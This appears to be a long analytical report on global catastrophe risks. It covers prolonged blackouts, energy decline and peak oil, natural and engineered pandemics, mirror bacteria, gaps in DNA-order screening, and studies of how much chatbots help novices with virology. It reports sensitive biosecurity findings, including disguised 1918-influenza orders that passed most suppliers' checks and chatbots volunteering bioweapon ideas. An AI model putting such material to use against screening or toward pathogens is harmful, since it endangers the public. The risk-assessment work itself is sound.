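A power failure that lasted months would probably require physical damage to many large transformers, the machines that change the voltage between power lines. Manufacturers build them to order, which often takes more than a year, and few spares exist. A severe solar storm, a coordinated attack or a nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere could in principle damage many at once. In 2014 *The Wall Street Journal* reported on a federal analysis that found that losing nine key substations on a hot day could black out the United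 States from coast to coast.

*What happens during a blackout*, a 2011 report by Germany's parliamentary technology office, examines a power cut lasting more than two weeks across several German states. In this scenario, phones fail early, water and fuel become scarce within days, and hospitals can barely function by the end of the first week. The authorities cannot keep the population supplied without large-scale outside help. A continent-wide blackout would leave much less of that help available.

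Blackouts don't always lead to disorder. During New York's 25-hour blackout in 1977, looters and arsonists damaged more than 1,600 shops and the police arrested about 3,800 people. When the city lost power again in 2003, there was little looting. Neither blackout lasted long enough for people to go hungry.

The most alarming estimate for a year without power, that up to 90% of Americans would die, has a weak source. At a congressional hearing in 2008, a congressman cited the number from a novel, and the chairman of a commission on electromagnetic attack said it was in the correct range. The 90% figure was not based on a model of food, water and disease.

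Researchers have done more careful work on farming. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a worldwide loss of electricity and industry would cut crop yields by 15–37% in the first year, depending on the crop, while farmers still had rationed stocks of fuel, fertiliser and pesticide. Once the stocks ran out, yields would be 35–48% lower, and up to 75% lower in some regions. Most African countries would lose less because their farmers use fewer industrial inputs. Much of the world's harvest feeds animals, so halving it would not starve half the population. But without working trucks and trains, food might not reach the people who need it. A shortfall this large could plausibly kill 800 million people.

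Data centres, including those that run AI, used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, less than 2% of the world total. They strain the grid mostly in places where many of them share one. In July 2024 about 60 data centres in Virginia switched to their own back-up power at almost the same moment, and grid operators had to balance the system after demand suddenly fell by 1,500 megawatts.

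### The case for a slow decline

Getting energy takes energy. Drillers burn fuel to reach oil, and factories use power to make solar panels. Researchers measure this with the energy return on investment (EROI), the energy obtained divided by the energy spent. The share left over for everything else is:

net share = 1 − 1/EROI

At an energy return on investment (EROI) of 30, about 97% of the energy produced is left for other uses. This share is 90% at an EROI of 10, 80% at 5 and 50% at 2. A falling EROI therefore does little harm at first and a great deal later. Gagnon, Hall and Brinker estimated in 2009 that the EROI of the world's oil and gas production had nearly halved, from 35 in 1999 to 18 in 2006, but this reduced the net share only from 97% to 94%.

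Other researchers have since also counted the energy used to refine fuels and turn them into electricity, and put the figure for fossil fuels at about 6. That would leave less room for further decline. It also makes solar and wind power look better by comparison, because they already deliver electricity.

Joseph Tainter's theory of collapse explains why a shrinking surplus could matter. Societies solve problems by becoming more complex, such as by adding officials, soldiers, roads or irrigation, all of which take energy to create and maintain. People choose the most effective solutions first, so each addition tends to bring a smaller benefit than the last. Eventually a society uses most of its surplus to keep itself going, has little left for emergencies, and loses the support of people who contribute more for less benefit. It can then break up under a shock that it would once have survived.

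Tainter's main example of collapse is Rome. Conquest brought in treasure and land at first, but later emperors had to pay for the defence of a huge frontier out of each year's farm produce. They raised taxes and reduced the silver in the coinage, which went from nearly pure under Augustus to less than 5% silver by about 270. Tainter thought that industrial societies had put off collapse by finding new sources of energy, above all coal and oil. He also thought that no modern country could collapse alone, because its neighbours would take it over or prop it up, so the next collapse would be worldwide.

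Complexity and its benefits are hard to measure, which makes the theory hard to test. Some societies have also simplified and survived. Tainter acknowledged that the Byzantine Empire did this in the seventh century, when it cut its army's costs and much of its administration. Greater complexity can also increase the supply of energy, since making solar panels requires a long industrial supply chain.

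*The Limits to Growth*, published in 1972, explored a similar worry with a computer model called World3. In the model, population and industrial capital grow exponentially until limits on farmland, non-renewable resources and pollution constrain them. In the "standard run", resources become so hard to extract that industry has to use more and more of its capital to obtain them. It can no longer replace its worn-out machines, so industrial output falls, followed by food production and eventually population. According to *Society is right on track for a global collapse*, the result would be decades of falling living standards rather than the end of humanity.

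Graham Turner compared the model with events in 2008 and again in 2012, and both times found that the standard run fitted the data best. Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, compared newer data with four scenarios and found two that fitted about equally well. In one, the world starts with twice the resources and collapses because of pollution, while in the other, technology keeps the decline milder. Neither is a collapse from energy shortage, and the differences in fit between the four scenarios were mostly small.

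Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, adjusted the model's settings to match the past 50 years more closely. This cut the model's overall error by 18%, although its match to the data on food and resources became slightly worse and its error on human welfare doubled. The adjusted model still projected a collapse, though a few years later and from higher peaks.

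These checks are weak evidence for a collapse because every scenario starts with growth, including those that end well. Nobody knows what resources the world has left, so Nebel and colleagues used fossil fuel consumption as a proxy. Consumption figures can confirm that people are burning fuel as fast as the model assumed, but not that it is about to run short. The standard run peaks at about the present, so a better test is close. If world industrial output keeps rising for another 20 years, that scenario will have been wrong.

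Economists raised other objections from the start. Nordhaus complained in 1973 that the model amounted to measurement without data. Others pointed out that it gave too little weight to prices. When a resource becomes scarce, its price rises, so buyers use less of it and companies look for more of it or for a substitute.

### How the peak oil forecasts turned out

The geologist M. King Hubbert proposed in 1956 that oil production in a region follows a bell-shaped curve. In its usual form, the yearly production depends on how much oil people have already extracted (*Q*) and how much they will ever extract (*U*):

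production = *rQ*(1 − *Q*/*U*)

Here *r* sets how fast production grows at the start. Production peaks when half the oil has been extracted, at *Q* = *U*/2. Hubbert expected American production to peak between 1965 and 1970. It peaked in 1970, so many people took the method seriously as a way to forecast world production.

In *Peaking of World Oil Production*, a 2005 report for the US government, Hirsch, Bezdek and Wendling predicted that a peak would bring very high prices and prolonged economic hardship, worst of all in poor countries. They did not consider the problem insoluble, but they worried about how long it would take to adapt. Replacing half of America's cars would normally take 10 to 15 years, and building enough plants to make substitute fuels would take at least a decade. They estimated that if governments waited for the peak before acting, the world would be short of liquid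 fuel for more than 20 years. A crash programme started 20 years before the peak might avoid a shortage altogether.

They also listed 12 forecasts of the peak. Five put it no later than about 2010, and two others gave dates up to 2020. The world used just under 80 million barrels of oil a day in 2003. In 2025 it used almost a third more, about 105 million, based on figures in WAM's *World oil demand forecast to fall by 2.7 mb/d in 2026* (2026).

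The pessimists were partly right. In 2010 the IEA announced that production of conventional crude, which flows easily from ordinary wells, had probably peaked in 2006 (Softpanorama, 2010). But companies responded to high prices by producing other kinds of oil. By fracturing shale rock to release its oil, they raised American crude production from about 5 million barrels a day in 2008 to more than 13 million in 2024, well above the 1970 peak, which had been thought final. The price of oil fell from $147 a barrel in July 2008 to less than $30 in early 2016.

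Hubbert's formula failed because *U* is not fixed. Hirsch and colleagues only partly allowed for this, noting that higher prices often add 10–20% to the oil that can be recovered from a well-managed field. The largest addition to *U* came from rocks that few people had counted as oilfields.

Fossil fuels have also become easier to replace. The cost of electricity from new solar farms fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2023, and electric cars can reduce demand for petrol. The 2026 shock seems to have sped up the switch. The IEA expects demand for road fuel to recover only slightly in 2027, partly because high prices are pushing drivers towards electric and more efficient vehicles.

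None of this proves that the next substitute will arrive in time. Friedrichs assumed that world oil production would fall by 2–5% a year after the peak and that nothing could fully replace it. At those rates, production would halve in 14 to 34 years, which is not much longer than the lead times that Hirsch and colleagues described. Even so, Friedrichs expected painful adjustment over a century or more, rather than immediate collapse or a smooth transition. He took that timescale from the American South, which needed about 100 years to modernise after the abolition of slavery. The analogy is poor, because Southern politics held back change more than any lack of alternatives did.

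### Is energy rightly missing from extinction estimates?

The XPT's organisers didn't ask about energy, so forecasters could include it only in the small risk they left for unnamed causes. In *The Precipice*, Ord counts resource depletion under "other environmental damage", which he gives a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century. Respondents to the World Economic Forum's survey ranked natural resource shortages sixth among risks over ten years, but they were rating shortages of food and water.

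Leaving energy out is sound when assessing the risk of extinction. Around a billion people were alive in 1800, when nearly all energy came from food, animals, wood, wind and water. A world without fuel or electricity could feed far fewer people than are alive now, but still vastly more than 5,000, the threshold below which the XPT counts humanity as extinct. The shortage would also ease as the population fell, because survivors would need less energy. An engineered virus could keep spreading among survivors, and a hostile AI system could keep searching for them, but a diesel shortage would do no further harm to villages that had learned to manage without diesel.

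The same reasoning doesn't work for collapse. Synthetic nitrogen fertiliser, most of it made with natural gas, helps feed roughly half of the world's people, and cities depend on powered pumps and transport every day. If the world's population fell back to its 1800 level, it would be the worst disaster in history, but humanity would not be close to extinction. Some of the deaths would probably come too late to count under the XPT's five-year limit.

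Forecasters have one good reason not to forecast energy shortages separately. Shortages often result from something else, such as war or a solar storm, and deaths already counted under that cause should not be counted again under energy. But leaving energy out is justified only if the forecasts for those other causes include the people who would die from a prolonged loss of power. The famine estimates for nuclear war, for example, leave out shortages of fuel and fertiliser.

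The absence of energy shortage from forecasts of collapse therefore reflects a gap in knowledge and is no reason to rank it last. Forecasters could begin to fill that gap by estimating the chance that half the world's people lose grid electricity for a year, for any reason, by 2100, and how many of them would die.

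## How dangerous is synthetic biology without AI?

No engineered pathogen is known to have caused an epidemic, so estimates of the danger start from natural pandemics, laboratory accidents, and the few states and groups that have tried to use disease as a weapon. On that record, another pandemic as bad as COVID-19 is likely this century, but one that kills a tenth of humanity is unlikely. The record provides almost no basis for estimating the chance of a pandemic that kills everyone.

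### How often natural pandemics happen

COVID-19 killed about 0.2% of the world's people in its first two years, based on the World Health Organization's estimate of 14.9 million excess deaths, compared with 1–5% for the 1918 influenza. Some older outbreaks were worse. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) cites estimates that the Black Death killed more than a quarter of Europeans and that the plague of Justinian killed 25 million people in the sixth century, over 10% of humanity at the time. Justinian's plague came in waves over decades, so it probably would not have met the XPT's threshold of a 10% loss within five years.

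Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, used 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945 to estimate how often the worst ones occur. They left out later epidemics because vaccines and treatments cut many of them short. Where they knew the death toll, they calculated each epidemic's intensity:

intensity = deaths / (world population × duration in years)

Among the more severe epidemics, the chance of reaching an intensity of at least *i* is roughly proportional to *i*^(−0.71). If the intensity threshold is raised tenfold, about a fifth as many epidemics reach it. The distribution of epidemic intensity is therefore heavy-tailed, like that of wars.

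The rate of new epidemics has varied greatly over the centuries. At the rate seen from 2000 to 2019, an epidemic as intense as that of 1918 would occur about once in 400 years, which means a 17% chance by 2100. One as intense as COVID-19 would occur about once in 59 years, based on reported deaths in its first 72 weeks. Lockdowns and contact tracing reduced those deaths. If eight times as many people would have died without these measures, COVID-19 was a once-in-209-years event. Marani and colleagues warn that environmental change could triple the rate of new diseases, and an epidemic like that of 1918 would then occur about once in 127 years.

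Their curve also gives a rough ceiling for natural catastrophes. To kill 10% of humanity within five years, an epidemic needs an average intensity of at least 2% a year, about 3.5 times that of 1918. The curve implies about one such epidemic every 1,000 years, which means about a 7% chance of one by 2100. The XPT's superforecasters and biorisk experts both put the chance at about 1%. They had good reason to go lower, since the curve describes a world mostly without modern medicine, and no epidemic in the data was that intense.

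In a conference abstract, Marani and colleagues estimated that a pandemic killing most of humanity would occur more than once every 12,000 years on average. This estimate, which the full paper doesn't include, extends their curve to a death rate nearly 90 times that of the 1918 pandemic. ÓhÉigeartaigh's review looked for credible accounts of how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of human extinction and found none.

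### Accidents

H1N1 influenza disappeared from humans in 1957. In May 1977 it turned up in northeast China and soon spread around the world. Most of those infected were under about 21 and had never been exposed to it. Its genes were almost identical to those of viruses collected around 1950. Influenza changes constantly as it spreads, so the virus had almost certainly spent most of the intervening years in a laboratory freezer.

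How the 1977 H1N1 flu virus got out is still disputed. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (2026) attributes the pandemic to an accidental release during laboratory work. *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences and Their Likely Origin* (2024) also allows for an escape from a trial of a live vaccine. Many of the 1977 samples had a trait typical of viruses weakened for use in vaccines, which would fit a trial. The timing would also fit. According to *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* (2006), a World Health Organization meeting in April 1976 urged extreme caution over plans to make live vaccines from a different H1N1 strain. The dispute matters for prevention because better laboratory containment would not stop a virus from spreading from volunteers in a vaccine trial.

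Either way, people probably started a pandemic without intending harm or designing the virus, which was an old natural one. Many older adults were already immune, and most cases were mild. Another release could be worse. In 2005 a supplier of laboratory test kits accidentally sent H2N2, another extinct human influenza virus, to laboratories in 18 countries. Nobody born after 1968 had immunity to it. Health authorities told the laboratories to destroy their samples.

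Nobody has proved whether COVID-19 came from an infected animal or a laboratory. If it came from a laboratory, accidents have killed far more people than all known biological attacks combined. Otherwise, the 1977 influenza is the only modern pandemic with a probable human origin.

### States and terrorists

Millett and Snyder-Beattie count eleven states that ran offensive biological weapons programmes in the twentieth century. Between 1915 and 2000 there were 18 cases of use or possible use. Japan's attacks on Chinese towns during the Second World War caused an average of 330 casualties each, and one set off a regional outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people.

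The Soviet biological weapons programme went furthest, employing tens of thousands of people. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, but the programme continued until 1992. Its scientists worked on agents that would be deadlier, hardier and more difficult to treat than natural ones. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. The programme shows that a state can hide work on this scale for decades, partly because the convention has no inspectors.

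There is no evidence that the Soviet Union or any other state tried to build a weapon that could wipe out humanity. A contagious weapon can spread back to the country that released it, so most governments would have little use for one. Millett and Snyder-Beattie think deterrence could still give states a reason to build a weapon that threatened everyone if world politics became less stable or the Biological Weapons Convention broke down.

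The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted to cause mass death, and it had money, trained scientists and several years in which the police left it largely alone. In the early 1990s its members tried to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin in and around Tokyo, but nobody is known to have died from either. The anthrax turned out to be a strain harmless to people. The cult then switched to nerve gas, which killed 13 people on the Tokyo underground in March 1995.

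Aum's failure was typical. Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy that assessed the risks of pathogen research in 2015, listed 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, including hoaxes and threats. The only one that killed anyone was the posting of anthrax letters in the United States in 2001, in which five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, though he died before he could be tried. If the FBI was right, the only deadly attack on the list came from someone with years of professional training and access to anthrax.

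### What an engineer could change, and what would stop them

Natural selection favours pathogens that spread, and a pathogen that kills its hosts too quickly often spreads less. This limits how bad natural diseases are likely to be. Millett and Snyder-Beattie point out that some known diseases kill almost everyone they infect if untreated, and others reach nearly every community on Earth, but none does both and also resists treatment. A designer would not be limited to what natural selection favours, and could release a pathogen in many places at once. Nobody knows whether it is biologically possible for one pathogen to combine such lethality, reach and resistance to treatment.

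Anyone who tried to cause harm with synthetic biology would need practical skill as well as knowledge. Scientists learn much of their laboratory technique by working beside people who already have it, and written instructions leave a lot out. Growing a microbe is also a different job from storing it or spreading it.

Testing is another obstacle. A disease may behave differently in people than in animals, so a designer could not be confident that a new pathogen would spread between people without first infecting someone. A failed test might expose the plot, and a successful one would start the outbreak before the attackers were ready. The Soviet Union could spend years on trial and error, but a small group probably couldn't.

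Killing nearly everyone would be much harder than killing many people. A disease would have to reach isolated populations, overcome rare genetic resistance and keep spreading after governments closed borders and people stayed at home. In one of the worst losses on record, the Western Abenaki, a Native American people, lost an estimated 98% of their population after Europeans brought diseases to which the Abenaki had no immunity. The same percentage loss worldwide would leave 160 million people alive, 32,000 times the XPT's threshold for extinction.

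Collapse would take far fewer deaths than extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes two scenarios from a 2023 study by Gopal and colleagues. In the "wildfire" scenario, one or more pandemics disrupt food, water, power and policing. In the "stealth" scenario, a disease infects most of humanity before anyone notices symptoms. The wildfire scenario could happen without an extreme death rate. If enough workers at power stations and water plants were ill or afraid to leave home, people could die from the breakdown as well as from the disease. COVID-19 did not cause such a breakdown, but it killed well under 1% of those it infected, and most essential workers kept going to work.

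### The 2017 estimates

Millett and Snyder-Beattie used three methods to estimate the chance that biological weapons or dangerous research would cause human extinction. They called the results initial guesses. The table converts their figures to risks over a century.

| Method | Chance of extinction in a century |
|---|---|
| Survey of risk specialists in 2008 | 1 in 50 |
| Research on possible pandemic pathogens | 1 in 625,000 to 1 in 12,500 |
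| Power law for terrorism | about 1 in 7,000 |
| Power law for war | about 1 in 20,000 |

The first figure is the median answer for an engineered pandemic in Sandberg and Bostrom's survey. Nobody had tested how accurate the respondents' forecasts were.

For the estimate based on research, the two authors started with Gryphon Scientific's finding that an accident in the United States had a 0.002% to 0.1% chance a year of starting a pandemic. They doubled this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplied it by four because they assumed that only a quarter of such research was American:

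0.002% × 2 × 4 = 0.016% a year

0.1% × 2 × 4 = 0.8% a year

These figures are for any pandemic that starts this way, and imply a chance of between about 1% and 45% by 2100. To estimate the chance of extinction, the two authors multiplied by 1 in 10,000. They admit this number is "somewhat arbitrary", and the final estimate rises or falls in proportion to it.

The power laws extend the pattern of past attacks and wars to events that kill more than 5 billion people. For terrorism, the chance that an attack kills more than *x* people is taken to be *x*^(−0.5). The two authors assumed one attack a year, and that one in ten attacks of this size would end in extinction:

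1 × (5,000,000,000)^(−0.5) × 0.1 ≈ 0.0000014 a year

The formula treats every attack as killing at least one person, yet only one of the 42 incidents on Gryphon's list did. Counting only deadly attacks would cut the estimate by a factor of about 40. But the pattern also comes partly from chemical attacks, such as Aum's use of nerve gas. That could make the estimate too low, because a contagious agent, unlike nerve gas, spreads from person to person and can go on killing long after its release.

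The highest figure in the table is 12,500 times the lowest. Forecasters in the XPT split in much the same way five years later. Superforecasters gave engineered pathogens a 0.01% chance of causing extinction by 2100, close to the power-law results, while biorisk experts gave 1%, which was closer to the survey. The low estimates are based on a past when few people could engineer a pathogen, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie say that relying on that past leaves out the main source of future risk.

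They also calculated whether prevention would be worth the money. Even on their lowest estimates, it was a bargain if future generations counted fully. When they discounted future benefits by 1% or 5% a year, saving a year of healthy life cost more than $100,000 on the research and power-law estimates, which is more than rich countries usually pay for one through healthcare.

### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. Life on Earth uses almost entirely one form of each. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* reports that early enthusiasts thought a mirror organism, made from the opposite forms, would be safe because it would barely interact with other life.

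In December 2024 Katarzyna Adamala and colleagues argued in *Science* that mirror bacteria, built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life, could be dangerous. Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might all fail to fight off a mirror bacterium. The viruses and predators that keep natural bacteria in check might not attack it, and most existing antibiotics would probably not work. Several of the scientists had once hoped to create mirror organisms. They published a 299-page technical report with the article, and estimated that the ability to make mirror bacteria was at least a decade away, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*.

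If the warnings about mirror bacteria are right, these bacteria would not face some of the obstacles that make extinction by disease so unlikely. They could live in soil and water without human carriers, and could destroy crops as well as infect people. Isolation would protect people less than it does against influenza.

Several researchers doubt that a mirror bacterium would survive outside a laboratory. *Mirror life at the crossroads* (Fujiwara, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) reports on two symposia in Japan where scientists debated the warning. Chikara Furusawa, who studies the evolution of microbes, argued that the bacterium would find little food it could use and would adapt slowly because it could not swap genes with natural organisms. He considered the global threat relatively low. His argument is weaker for a bacterium built to be hardy than for a fragile one that cannot make everything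 it needs.

Other participants objected to banning research on a danger that nobody had demonstrated. They pointed to possible drugs and materials, and feared that new rules would be hard to remove. Most people at one of the symposia saw no problem with making fragile mirror cells, as long as laboratories kept them contained. However, many of the hoped-for drugs need only mirror molecules, not living mirror organisms. *Microbial Primer* suggests testing part of the warning more safely by studying how natural bacteria grow on mirror nutrients, which would indicate how mirror bacteria might grow on natural ones.

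Institutions have mostly sided with the warning. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers called the risks "extraordinarily high" and recommended a global forum to develop rules. UNESCO's bioethics committee called for a moratorium. In July the U.S. Government's *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026) barred federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which broadly means work that could make a biological agent more harmful. The policy also covers the creation of mirror organisms. CITI Program, a research training provider, explains that the policy does not ban private work and that doing so would need a new law. There is also no binding international ban.

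No group is known to be trying to make a mirror organism, and experts estimate that the ability to make one is 10 to 30 years away (Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*). One scientist at the Japanese symposia thought that even 100 years might not be enough. So mirror life adds little to the risk over the next few years but could add a great deal by 2100. The XPT's forecasters gave their answers two years before the warning about mirror life and may not have considered it.

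### Cheaper DNA and incomplete screening

Companies make DNA to order for researchers worldwide. The price of a synthetic gene has fallen from several dollars per letter of genetic code in the early 2000s to less than ten cents. This helps people develop vaccines, but it also means that someone seeking a dangerous pathogen may no longer need to steal a sample or find one in nature. The new American policy accounts for this risk by denying funding to research that re-creates extinct or eradicated agents.

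Many DNA suppliers screen orders by comparing the requested DNA with lists of dangerous sequences and checking who the customer is. Members of an industry group founded in 2009 do this voluntarily and say they account for about 80% of the market. Customers can still go to a supplier that doesn't screen, and laboratories can now make DNA themselves with small machines.

Screening can also miss dangerous orders. In a test reported in 2024, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus with 38 suppliers, and 36 sent the pieces.

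Governments have been slow to make screening of DNA orders compulsory. In 2024 the United States adopted rules requiring federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen. Executive Order 14292 of May 2025 required officials to revise or replace those rules within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. The order also led to the funding policy announced in NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The European Commission proposed a legal duty to screen in December 2025. In autumn 2026, The Straits Times still listed screening among the safeguards countries ought to adopt. Daisuke Kiga, a synthetic biologist at the Japanese symposia, suggested extending controls to mirror genes, which he thought more practical than defining forbidden research.

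Most of the failed attacks took place when synthetic DNA was expensive or unavailable, so they are less reassuring now that it is cheaper. But a group like Aum would still face most of the difficulties that defeated Aum, because it would need the skill to turn DNA into a working pathogen and a way to test the result. Better screening of DNA orders would make such a group's task harder. It would do much less to stop a state that can make its own DNA, and nothing to prevent an accident in a laboratory that is allowed to have the pathogen.

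## How much does AI add to the biological threat?

AI systems now answer difficult virology questions better than most specialists, but the only sizeable laboratory trial found no significant benefit for beginners who used them. In a 2025 survey, experts thought that more capable models could make a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths about five times as likely in a given year, and that safeguards could remove most of the increase. That threshold is far short of a collapse. Nobody has published a laboratory trial of how much AI helps trained biologists, who need less help than beginners to do serious harm.

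### Chat models and design tools

Uplift is how much more a person achieves with an AI system than with other available means, such as the internet. Most research on it concerns general chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude, which are large language models (LLMs) that learn from vast amounts of text. They can summarise research, draft a plan and suggest why an experiment failed. They help more with the reading and planning before laboratory work than with the work itself.

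Biological design tools learn from DNA or protein sequences and propose new ones. They help with only one stage, choosing a sequence, and their users need enough training to set a useful goal and judge the results. Neither kind of AI can grow a microbe, keep it alive in storage or establish how a disease would spread among people.

Chat models could enable more people to make existing pathogens, which would make an attack more likely. Design tools could in principle help a skilled team make something worse than any natural disease, which would make an attack more severe. A collapse would probably require this second kind of help, but most of the evidence concerns the first.

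### What the knowledge tests measure

The first studies found that AI helped little. In 2024 researchers at RAND had teams plan biological attacks with or without a chatbot, and the two sets of plans were about equally workable. OpenAI ran a similar test with GPT-4 that year and found small gains that were not statistically significant. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed such work, called much of it speculative, and found no immediate risk from the models of the time. Those models are now obsolete, so these studies are mainly of historical interest.

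In April 2025 SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic prevention, and several partners released the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). A typical question describes a failed experiment and asks for the most likely cause. The answers are hard to find online, and some questions depend on images or on know-how that scientists usually pass on in person. TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* reported that virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%.

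Scores have kept rising. By spring 2026 the latest models scored between 55% and 61%, level with teams of the best human virologists, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) claims that a newer model, Beam, is also among the top performers. Its developers tested it only on the 107 questions that need no images, and they say the test measures relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material.

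A beginner may not be able to use everything that a high-scoring model offers. Scale Labs, the research division of the AI company Scale AI, worked with SecureBio and two universities to test novices on several sets of biology questions. Novices with chatbots clearly outperformed those with only the internet, and on several sets they beat trained experts. But on the VCT they scored 28%, about half of what the latest models score alone. Some of that gap may be because the latest models are better than the ones the novices used, but the novices also generally did worse than their own chatbots did alone.

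The study's main result was a 4.16-fold gain in accuracy for novices using AI. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary, points out that this was a rise from about 5% of questions answered correctly to about 17%. A fourfold gain may still matter if it carries over to practical work, but a test on a computer can't establish whether it does.

### What happened when novices went into a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI helps novices with biology. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best chat models available at the time, and 76 to use only the internet. The models did not have the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

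For eight weeks, participants worked four hours a day in a well-equipped laboratory, alone and without instruction. They attempted five tasks that represent the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus common in gene therapy. The main measure of success was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

Four people (5.2%) in the AI group succeeded, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. The difference is far too small to be statistically significant. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. Their clearest advantage was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues broke the tasks down into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

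Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after the trial ended, so it is weaker evidence than a test chosen in advance.

### What the trial can and cannot rule out

The trial found no statistically significant effect, but it could have missed a real one. The interval includes a reduction of about a quarter, no effect, and more than a doubling. The same model gives an 85.5% chance that AI helps at least a little. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. One or two lucky participants could have changed the result, according to *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* by Active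 Site, the non-profit that ran the trial.

The trial is evidence against a very large effect. Based on completion numbers alone, the AI group's completion rate was 1.4 percentage points lower than the internet group's, with a 95% range for the difference of roughly −10 to +7 points. Specialists and superforecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish, a gap of 15 points. They were wrong both about how much mid-2025 models would help beginners in these conditions and about how many beginners would succeed without AI.

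In reflections published by METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, one of the trial's authors writes that the results led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. He also warns that trials may underestimate what AI can do in the real world, because people need time to learn how to use it. In this trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine. But participants who used AI more were no more successful at growing cells, so practice alone may not make much difference.

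The trial was also easier than a real attempt because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and let participants complete the tasks separately. Someone who succeeded had not shown that they could set up a laboratory or make a dangerous virus, let alone spread one.

Four new models came out while the trial was under way, and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial of the models released in 2026. Preparing the first trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million. METR's author suggests running such trials about twice a year so that developers can check whether they are interpreting their quicker tests correctly.

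### Is hands-on skill still a barrier?

The sceptics' main argument is that someone making a biological weapon has to succeed at many physical steps in a row. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, gives the example of seven steps that each have a 50% chance of success:

0.5^7 ≈ 0.8%

If AI made one of the steps certain to succeed, the chance of completing the whole chain would only double, to 1.6%. Olvera thinks that AI helps substantially with the initial research and much less with the later steps, which take equipment, practice and judgement. Past weapons programmes employed experienced teams because those steps need practice and judgement.

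But modest help with every step could have a larger combined effect. If AI raised the chance of success at each step from 50% to 60%, the chance of completing the chain would be 2.8%, or 3.6 times as high. The trial gives some support for this pattern, because participants with AI made slightly better progress at nearly every stage, but the final results did not show the expected gain. The calculation also assumes a single attempt and independent steps, whereas a patient group can try again, and someone who is good at one step is probably good at others.

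The trial's transcripts also weaken the argument from skill. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, SecureBio and RAND found that the models had often given participants wrong advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only barrier. This was a particular problem in DNA assembly, where the models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials. Better models could remove that obstacle even if users' hands-on skill did not improve. More than half of the internet group also managed to grow cells, a task that specialists had expected to be hard to learn without a teacher.

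On the other hand, participants in both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Watching someone do a task may teach manual skills better than reading about it. Beginners also struggle to recognise bad advice, so an experienced scientist might gain more from the same model. In a 2026 Anthropic test, biologists with doctorates wrote better plans for biological attacks with AI than with the internet alone, although no plan was fully workable. It is unknown whether experts would also gain in the laboratory.

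People also disagree about how many would attempt a biological attack. David Manheim, who runs a research group on large-scale risks, said in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that most people don't want to commit terrorism, and that those who do rarely have the expertise and money to make a biological weapon. Anthropic's Dario Amodei worries that AI could supply the missing expertise, and that one of the many people with a motive would eventually use it. The two may well agree that skilled attackers have been rare, but they disagree about whether that will last, and the historical record can't settle the question.

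Some sceptics add that chatbots only repeat what is already public. AI companies gave a similar answer in April 2026, after biosecurity experts who test their products told The New York Times about disturbing responses. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that Stanford microbiologist David Relman said one chatbot volunteered ideas he had not thought to ask about. Jasper Götting of SecureBio argues that receiving a finished answer is really different from having to find and combine the pieces yourself. Novices' scores with and without chatbots support him, at least on written questions.

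### AI that designs genomes

In 2025 researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used Evo, an AI model trained on DNA, to write whole genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect only bacteria. They tested roughly 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses that killed *E. coli* bacteria. *Silicon meets DNA*, in the Hindustan Times, describes this as the first time generative AI had helped write a complete, functional genome.

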